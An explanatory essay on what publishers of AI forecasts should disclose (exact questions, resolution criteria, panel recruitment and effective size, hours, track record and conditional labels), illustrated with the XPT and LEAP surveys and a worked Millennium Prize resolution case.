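# What should be disclosed with a published AI forecast: panel, hours, track record and resolution criteria

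## AI forecasts as a basis for decisions, and what a bare number leaves out

An AI forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or how much harm it will cause by some future date. Researchers make these estimates by surveying specialists, running forecasting tournaments, reading prices off prediction markets, and extending trends in the computing power used for AI. Governments, companies and funders often see only a single number in a briefing or headline.

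In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and the figures alone give a reader no basis for choosing between them.

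It gets worse when one looks at what else the same people answered. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported all of the following medians.

| What the question covered, and who answered | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100; everyone who answered (29 and 88 people) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 (30 and 88) | 12% | 2.13% |
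| AI causes extinction by 2100; only people who also filled in a follow-up survey (21 and 78) | 2% | 0.225% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming human-level AI by 2070 (23 and 78) | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100; only the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' answers (5 and 16) | 0.24% | 0.088% |

A journalist could call any figure in the middle column "AI experts' estimate of the risk", and the largest is fifty times the smallest. Some of the differences come from how the questions were worded. The main tournament counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as "extinction". The follow-up question that assumed human-level AI had no such threshold and did not name AI as the cause. The 0.24% figure comes from five people.

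### The two projects behind most of the numbers

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and wrote out their reasons throughout. The organizers paid for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Under this method, participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and closer predictions scored better.

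Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially shifted the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people look for confirming evidence when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetimes. The format may also have contributed. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of hasty notes from teammates and of waiting a week or more for a reply. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

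The institute's other large project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025 and should run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, whom the team chose as the sort of people policymakers would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Respondents see the rules for settling each question before answering, and their pay depends partly on how accurate their forecasts are.

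Repeated surveys show how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert predicted that, by the end of the year, the longest software task an AI model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a skilled human 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR, the organization that runs this test, put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A reader who sees "3.4 hours by December" without the survey dates can't tell that a model had nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

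### What the terms mean

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, or the expected value of a quantity, by a given date. The two types are easy to confuse when both are percentages. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. That 18% is a predicted quantity, whereas the XPT's 3% is a probability. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, which is 78 years for the XPT's extinction question.

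A panel forecast combines the answers of a group of people, the panel, into one figure, most often the median. The median discards much of the information in those answers. With 29 experts, it is the fifteenth answer in order of size. If that answer is 3%, the published figure is 3% whether the fourteen answers above it are all 4% or all 90%.

A forecast resolves when its date has passed and someone determines what happened, following rules called resolution criteria. Once enough questions have resolved, a forecaster's calibration can be checked, which means comparing its stated probabilities with how often the events happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it put at 70% will have happened. A forecaster's track record is its scored accuracy on resolved questions.

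The commonest score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Lower is better. Take two questions, of which only the first turns out "yes":

- Forecasts of 80% and 30%: ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065
- Forecasts of 50% and 50%: ((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25

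A baseline is a simple forecast used to judge whether a score is any good. For yes-or-no questions, one baseline is to always answer 50%, which takes no knowledge and earns a Brier score of 0.25. Anyone who scores worse than that would have done better to answer 50% every time. For quantities, a common baseline is "no change", the assumption that next year's value will equal this year's.

Brier scores and calibration work badly on the extinction question. If humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, both nearly perfect. Survival is 97% likely on one view and 99.62% likely on the other, so observing it would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. Calibration doesn't help either, because an event with a 0.38% probability should happen about once in 263 tries, and there is only one case to observe.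 When the horizon is long and the probability is small, the outcome will never do much to distinguish a careful forecast from a careless one. Readers have to judge the forecast by how people made it, which they can do only if the publisher tells them.

### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

Much of what circulates as AI forecasting is not forecasting. A scenario, for example, describes a course of events in detail without giving its probability, to help people prepare. The OECD (2025) reported that scenarios from its Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input to its Global Strategy Group's discussion of how the world might govern AI. Quoting one of these scenarios as an OECD prediction would be a misreading.

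A projection is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold. Models that extend trends in processing power and hardware investment to calculate a date for human-level AI are projections. They become forecasts only when someone also states how likely the assumptions are to hold.

Conditional forecasts can be very informative, but the condition needs to be reported with the number. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP panelists' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Neither number is the experts' overall estimate of the risk, which also depends on how likely each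 scenario is. If, for simplicity, these were the only two possible scenarios, a reader who thinks rapid progress 25% likely would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, and a reader who thinks it 75% likely would get 8%. Without the condition, the 10% figure could be reported as "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe", which the panel did not forecast.

There is a reasonable case for giving the numbers less weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Its opening pages disclose that language models drafted it under the direction of researchers who checked it. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and on this view planners should prepare for AI the same way.

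That seems right for deciding whether to have a contingency plan at all. It helps less in deciding how much to spend on the plan, or how soon, because the difference between 3% and 0.38% may matter a lot. Even someone who wants only the scenario needs to know which event the forecasters had in mind. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, for example, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

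### Where forecasts enter decisions

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks AI companies to forecast the dangers of their own models. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories sort each large-scale danger, such as help with cyberattacks, into tiers of rising severity. For each danger with tiers, they estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other companies. It must come with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

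This disclosure duty covers the reasoning behind a forecast fairly well but hardly covers the forecaster. A signatory need not say who produced the estimate, how long they took, or how accurate the company's previous estimates were. Other provisions fill part of the gap. The tiers must be measurable, so a predicted date could be checked later. Each update to a company's safety framework carries a date, a version number and a change log, and the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted text within five business days, so officials can compare successive estimates. The rules on safety margins come closest to covering track record, since companies allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". But those rules govern whether a model's risk is acceptable now and don't apply to the timeline estimates.

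The company is also forecasting something it partly controls, since it can bring a training run forward or delay it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Independence is hard to arrange here because only the company knows its own plans, so full disclosure is the next best option.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the gains from faster research against the danger that new biological knowledge makes engineered pandemics more likely, using forecasts from the XPT as inputs for the danger. The tournament's superforecasters and domain experts disagreed substantially. Once the possibility of extinction is included, the case for speeding up science depends so heavily on whose forecasts one uses that the choice can change the advice.

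People who disagree about a risk can still make the same decision. When the XPT's organizers invited participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid different existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about the danger. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast can also choose differently because their goals or limits differ. They add that decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would lower it to 10%.

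All the information about how a forecast was made is its metadata, and most of it would fit on a disclosure sheet, a short standard form that the publisher issues with the number. Weather services, the writers of clinical guidelines and US intelligence agencies have worked out reporting habits of their own from which AI forecasters can borrow. For an AI forecast the sheet should give, in this order:

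1. the exact question and its resolution criteria;
2. the panel's size, how the organizers recruited it, and how independent its members are;
3. the members' financial and professional interests, and the quality of the evidence they relied on;
4. the hours they spent, the materials they saw and the incentives they had;
5. the track record of the forecasters or the method, set against a baseline;
6. the spread of the answers, the averaging rule and the format in which people answered;
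7. how likely the event is and, separately, how well founded that judgment is, together with the main assumptions and any revisions since the first version.

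## Stating the question and its resolution criteria

The question comes first on the sheet because the panel, hours and track record all describe an answer, and the answer means little to readers who have seen only a paraphrase of the question. A publisher should print the exact wording shown to forecasters, the definitions, the deadline and the data source. It should also say who decides the outcome and how they settle disputes, what happens if the source disappears, and whether the question is conditional on something else.

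Murphy and colleagues print the full text of the questions from LEAP's first three surveys in an appendix. One question, which fills in nearly every field, concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models.

| Field | What LEAP published for its FrontierMath question |
|---|---|
| Wording | The highest percentage accuracy that any AI model achieves on FrontierMath by each date |
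| Definitions | Difficulty tiers 1 to 3 only; the harder Tier 4 does not count |
| Deadline | January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031 |
| Data source | Scores reported by Epoch AI |
| Who decides, and disputes | A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) confirms the score; no dispute procedure |
| If the source fails | At least three outside experts advise FRI; if Epoch changes the problems, FRI commissions a test on the April 2025 set |
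| Conditional? | No |

The gap is in the fifth row. FRI writes the questions, pays the forecasters partly by accuracy and decides the outcomes, so it should say what forecasters can do if they think FRI has misread a score.

A question's exact wording includes its background material, because forecasters start from it. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it showed panelists a baseline of 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their paper, and the midpoint of their new range is 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the baseline panelists saw and about four times the revised one. In a question on jobs, LEAP's table gave the 2024 total for a sample of blue-collar occupations as 4,530,000 instead of 4,178,000. The text below the table correctly put that year's growth at 2.67%, but anyone who calculated growth from the printed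 totals would have got 11%. Murphy and colleagues rightly kept the wrong total in the appendix and flagged it in a footnote, since silently correcting the table would misstate the question panelists had answered.

### How specifications go wrong

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil calls a question ambiguous if nobody can tell which outcomes would settle it, and misaligned if it is clear but measures something other than what the asker cares about.

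LEAP's third survey asked what share of their weekly lessons American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Forecasters read the question in opposing ways, so the team dropped it from the analysis. Forecasters can also miss ambiguity in their own questions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions for the year five months early. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI-proved theorems, the forecaster thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found on checking that it was "more ambiguous than I assumed".

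Misaligned questions are harder to spot because they resolve without dispute. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper qualifies if its abstract contains at least one word from a list of AI keywords. An article attacking the use of AI in hospitals would count, but a chemistry paper whose authors used AI at every stage and didn't mention it in the abstract would not. The question also has a weak data source. FRI promises to repeat the original study if its authors don't, but the keyword list is unpublished, and a different list would give a different percentage.

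AI developers can influence some of the measures used to judge their models, for example by training a model on a benchmark's problems, deliberately or not. Under LEAP's FrontierMath question, FRI may adjust or disqualify a score if such contamination has substantially raised it. This clause replaces the original problem with a smaller one, since the text doesn't specify how large an adjustment would be.

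A last group of questions never resolves. LEAP asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will reach each level of a scale that runs from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. According to the question text, FRI will not resolve the question because it is inherently subjective. Yet the report's summary lists the result, a 32% chance that AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", beside forecasts that will be resolved. A label should identify it as an opinion.

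### The 23% chance of "rapid" progress

In its first survey, LEAP gave panelists three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs up to five days long, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer. A capability counts only if an AI system has it reliably and costs no more than a 2025 professional would. FRI then asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match? It will resolve the question by asking the panel to choose in December 2030. The appendix calls this resolution by "ground truth", although it depends on the panel's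 opinion.

The report, published on November 10, 2025, stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. FRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum was even less precise, giving 23% as the chance of the scenario itself.

Four days later Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress and that panelists had no option for stagnation. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that "best match" covers this because slow is the closest description if AI stalls. That is fair, but the 28% that went to "slow" then covers everything from the full scenario down to no progress, and should be labeled "slow or slower".

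On November 20, Bouchard added the more damaging objection that panelists had predicted a share of votes, which is not a probability. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would pick "slow" and someone 99% sure of it should both answer 30%. Likewise, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the national vote is not the same as giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

Two imaginary panelists show how far apart the readings can be:

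- Panelist A is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. With three options the most popular must get at least a third of the votes, so A thinks there is no chance that "rapid" comes first.
- Panelist B thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. B's probability that "rapid" comes first is 23%.

Both would write down 23%.

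Murphy defended the original presentation as an appeal to "intersubjective resolution", in which a crowd's later judgment stands in for a fact that nobody can look up. This defense has more merit than Bouchard allowed, because a predicted vote share can double as a probability when the voters will nearly all agree and the scoring rewards predicting the average. Bouchard's analogy was to ask what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Bouchard argued that anyone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if the forecaster's pay depends on squared error, answering 100% has an expected penalty of 0.49, while answering 51% has one of 0.51 × 0.49² + 0.49 × 0.51² ≈ 0.25. The best answer is therefore 51%, which is the forecaster's probability.

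The volcanologists will agree, but the LEAP panel probably won't be unanimous in 2030, because people already disagree about the present. Murphy mentioned in the same exchange that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while critics on the forum found it extremely ambitious.

By December 2, FRI had corrected both the report and the forum post, after another forum user, titotal, had pressed the same point. Both now say that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The change matters because anyone combining LEAP's two conditional estimates of catastrophe into one figure needs a probability of rapid progress, and may mistakenly use the 23%, which is a forecast of how panelists will answer.

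### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by July 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

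The answer is "No" unless there are credible reports by Clay that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. FRI decides whether the assistance was substantial by asking five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

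On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and a computer has checked every step.

Whether Clay has reported a solution is open to interpretation. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. It also describes the work still needed to reach "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. A resolver could read this as a credible report that a solution exists, or as a report that someone has announced one.

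If "solution" means one that Clay has accepted, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets the timeline. A refereed publication of worldwide repute must publish the work, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Clay does not decide whether to appoint a committee of three or more to examine the work until those conditions are met. Even if a journal had printed the Riemann proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would run until November 2028. For a "Yes" by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who read the criteria this way should have answered close to zero for 2027, however fast they expected AI to improve.

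FRI also cannot clear the matter up by asking Clay, whose rules bar anyone affiliated with it from accepting requests to recognize a solution. Clay does not explain its decisions, and it keeps its deliberations private for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree to release them.

The looser reading of "solved" seems better. Panelists read in LEAP's background text that Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, the year he began posting the proof online. Clay didn't award the prize until 2010. Panelists had good reason to think "solved" meant the same thing in the question a few lines later, and in that sense the Riemann hypothesis was solved in 2026.

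The remaining step is the vote of the five mathematicians. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is clear testimony, but the specialists still have to judge whether the AI's part is original, which is hard when people are only beginning to understand the proof. The criterion "could not have been produced without the AI" also has no time limit. The conjecture had stood for 167 years, which points to yes, but a mathematician who thinks people would have proved it by 2100 could honestly vote no. If the mathematicians apply the criteria sensibly, though, the question should resolve "Yes" for all three dates once they have voted.

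An earlier case would have been harder. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as one that "has apparently been settled", and it is anyone's guess whether "apparently" disqualifies a report from being credible. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that OpenAI would not claim the prize, and questioned whether a result for a fluid under an applied force meets Clay's formulation. (The official problem description does permit a smooth force in the versions that ask for a breakdown of the equations.)

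The AI's share is also less clear. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed the paper but acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. Quanta Magazine reported that the work relied heavily on earlier research by the mathematician Diego Córdoba.

FRI could have avoided the argument over "credible reports" by resolving the question from Clay's public list, which gives a status for each problem. On November 21, according to the Japanese explainer 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026), the list showed Navier–Stokes as "Active" and the Riemann hypothesis, one day after the announcement, as "Unsolved". This criterion would be easy to check, but it would depend on how promptly Clay updates the page.

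Other forecasters have asked what sounds like the same question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), also on Metaculus, asks only about the next problem to be solved. Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted Clay Institute submission". Clay does not take submissions, so the question can never resolve by the second route.

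| Question | Forecast | What the Riemann proof does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues: AI solves or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 (median expert) | Probably "Yes", if the five mathematicians agree |
| Metaculus: AI works independently | Median date December 2035 (17 forecasters) | Probably nothing, since Alpöge guided the work |
| isinlor: AI solves the next problem | 38% (230 forecasters) | Nothing, if Navier–Stokes counts as solved first |
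| Mantic: AI solves one, with proof of publication | None given | Nothing until a journal publishes it |

A newspaper could report any of these as the forecast for "AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem".

### Letting a person or a council decide

When no data source can show whether an event has happened, a question can be resolved by a named person's judgment. There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can do, so the XPT organizers asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

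Naming one well-known person is cheap, and it can't end in a tied vote. But it turns a forecast about AI into a forecast about AI and Bostrom:

P(Bostrom affirms) = P(AGI) × P(affirms if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(affirms if no AGI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 is 12% likely, that Bostrom would acknowledge it 70% of the time, and that there is a 1% chance he would declare it prematurely. The forecast is then 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 9%, the experts' figure. A forecaster who is sure AGI won't arrive would still forecast 1%, the superforecasters' figure, solely because of the same chance of a premature declaration. When the forecast probability is this small, a slight chance of an odd resolution can make up most of it. The publisher also has to say what happens if the judge dies, declines to answer or gives an ambiguous answer such as "in a sense".

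A council spreads that risk. LEAP usually falls back on at least three experts who are not on the panel. Its question on AI-discovered drugs calls for at least five, who decide by majority whether a company's use of AI was significant. But Gil points out that if the arbiters are hard to predict, forecasters have to guess how they will rule instead of thinking about the event, and some will choose not to take part. Whoever publishes the question can make the council predictable by also publishing who will appoint it, the statement its members will vote on, the majority required and the date of the vote. After the vote, the council should publish its reasons.

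When the panel serves as the council that resolves a question, its make-up matters too. LEAP's scenario question calls for a 2030 panel similar to the current one, which it lists as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. In the next survey, a question that will also go to the panel after 2030 lists the current panel as 30% computer scientists and 20% economists. The two groups gave similar forecasts, so the shift may make little difference, but someone will have to decide which mix "similar" refers to.

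Definitions also need dates, because by 2030 people may use "AGI" or "a competent human assistant" to mean something different from what they mean now. LEAP handles this well in places. Its scenarios refer to the pay of a 2025 professional and the standards of 2025 publishers, and its FrontierMath question specifies the April 2025 problems. If a definition has to change, the publisher should give the new one a version number and open a new question. Gil suggests closing the old question to further forecasts and scoring it under the rules that people saw when they answered.

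### Precision against relevance

Gil describes a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for national security reasons, so the market resolved "No". Traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost money. People who had used the market to learn whether a launch was coming were not misled, because the traders had forecast the launch itself without considering the confirmation requirement.

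The same split applies to LEAP's Millennium question for 2027. A panelist who hadn't read Clay's rules gave a forecast about AI and mathematics, which is what a science minister would want, but might score badly on it. A panelist who had read the rules and applied them strictly gave a low number, which the minister would mistake for doubt about AI. Precise criteria mislead readers most when the forecasters know the details and the readers don't.

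Loose wording would bring back the problem with the schools question. A tight criterion is usually best for outcomes that are due within a few years and that somebody already measures. For distant dates, or for ideas such as AGI, a council told to follow the purpose of the question will probably serve readers better than a rule that events can make absurd. In either case, the publisher can add a sentence saying what the question is meant to track, so that the council has a stated purpose to follow and readers can see where the criterion differs from it.

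It also helps to ask several narrow questions about one concern, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has done. Forecasters have limited attention, so a publisher can add only so many questions.

### Labelling a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast needs to specify both the outcome and the condition. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. Without a condition, the median respondent in each group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Assuming "rapid" AI progress, experts forecast growth of around 4% and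 a fall in labor force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050.

"Economists expect AI to cut participation to 55%" would be wrong in several ways. It drops the condition. It also blames AI for the whole decline of seven percentage points, when the forecasters attributed only about half of it to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. And economists were only one of the groups. A usable label would be:

> If AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks (full definition, version and date attached), experts forecast that US labor force participation will fall from 62% now to 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall to AI. Without that condition, they forecast a small decline, in line with an aging population. The same experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress is to be stated.

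The last line lets a reader check the numbers against one another. If growth would be 4% with rapid progress and 2.0% otherwise, an overall forecast of 2.5% implies that rapid progress is about 25% likely, since 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The check is rough because medians don't have to average this way and the 2.0% is borrowed from the official baseline, but a publisher who gave a probability of 5% or 70% would still need to explain the discrepancy.

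The condition needs resolution criteria of its own. The 4% can be scored only if progress turns out to be rapid, so without criteria for "rapid", people will argue about whether to score it. The term has already been described in more than one way. In LEAP's question, AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them, while in the NBER abstract it surpasses human performance on many tasks, which is a weaker condition. Readers can't know whether the two sets of forecasts are conditional on the same scenario unless both publishers attach the full definition.

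Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they differ over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how fast AI will progress. Most of the disagreement is therefore in the conditional forecasts, and a publisher who released only the 2.5% figure would hide it. A forecast of 4% growth in a world with rapid AI progress doesn't show how much growth a government would gain by speeding AI up, because such worlds may also have heavy investment and open trade, which raise growth on their own. Someone weighing that policy needs forecasts with and without it, and publishers should state whether a forecast is conditional on AI progress or on a policy.

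## Describing the panel: size, recruitment and independence

Readers need to know who answered the question, but most publishers give a headcount and little else. A large panel, such as the 339 experts reported in LEAP's abstract, is good evidence of what experts think, provided the organizers recruited it well. It may be barely better than a panel of 22 at predicting what will happen.

### What a bigger panel buys

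Suppose half of all AI experts expect some event, and a survey reaches a random sample of n of them. The share in the sample will typically differ from a half by √(0.25/n), by chance. That is 10.7 percentage points for 22 people, about the number of AI experts who filled in the XPT's follow-up survey, and 2.7 points for 339 people. Halving the error takes four times as many people.

Estimates from very small panels, like the one behind the XPT's 0.24% figure for extinction, are less reliable than they look. If five people are drawn at random from a wider group, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five answers fall on the same side of the group's median, which puts the median outside the full range of their answers.

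Accuracy works differently because panelists make the same mistakes. Let each panelist's error (the forecast minus the outcome) have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two panelists' errors. The error of the panel's average then has the variance

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term in the brackets adds up the panelists' own variances, and the second adds up what every pair has in common. If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. To find how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual panel, call that number m, set σ²/m equal to the expression above, and solve:

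m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the panel's effective size.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 people | 22 people | 339 people | No limit on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22 | 339 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, expanding a panel from 22 people to 339 cuts the typical error of its average forecast by about 5%, compared with about 75% if the errors were independent.

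Panelists share errors because they follow the same news, look at the same benchmarks and start from the same background text. Extra LEAP panelists would have started from the same 2% baseline for AI-assisted work hours, which LEAP later revised. Panelists can also share errors through no fault of their own. If a war stops chip production in 2028, every forecast from 2025 that depends on chips will miss in the same direction.

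The value 0.3 is only an illustration. A publisher with enough resolved questions can measure a panel's effective size directly by dividing its members' average squared error by the average squared error of their combined forecast. If these errors are 100 and 30, the panel is equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters as skilled as its members. FRI could publish LEAP's effective size as the questions resolve.

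Some direct evidence on team size comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, although the forecasters are AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of these bots with ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where 0 is a tie. The ten best bots together scored −0.26 per question. All 274 together scored −12.08, meaning they gave the eventual outcome roughly 11% less probability than the professionals did. In the spring season, the best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse.

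The early gains and the flat stretch up to ten are about what the formula predicts. The later decline comes from adding weaker bots, which the formula doesn't account for because it treats all members as equally skilled. The bots were also less varied than you might expect from their number. Among the bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey after the spring season, the ten who placed highest all used a recent GPT model from OpenAI.

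Human crowds have the same problem. Murphy and colleagues note that the "wisdom of the crowd" argument is usually made for independent and unbiased judgments. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

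AI progress looks like one of the areas where forecasts are biased. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Pooling the three groups' forecasts won't remove the error, because they all erred in the same direction.

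Whom the organizers recruit therefore matters more for accuracy than how many people they recruit. If 22 people's errors correlate at 0.1, the group is equivalent to 7.1 independent forecasters, more than twice the equivalent number for 339 people whose errors correlate at 0.3. A big panel is still useful for comparing professions and, as questions resolve, identifying the most accurate members. LEAP's team plans to do both.

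### How LEAP found its experts

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from whom it recruits. Murphy and colleagues built theirs from four professions and published the recipe for each:

- **Computer scientists:** highly cited AI authors in several age groups, and lead authors of the top-rated papers at two leading conferences.
- **Economists:** highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
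- **Industry:** contributors to leading AI models, and technical staff at the 30 AI companies that had raised the most money.
- **Policy:** research staff picked at random, five from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programs.

The team added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. It disclosed in the appendix that a clerical error led it to invite 57 economists from one ranking instead of 50.

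Too few people accepted at first, so the team extended the frame from 1,773 names to 4,013.

| Profession | Full frame | Took part | Share | Counted in the headline 339 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

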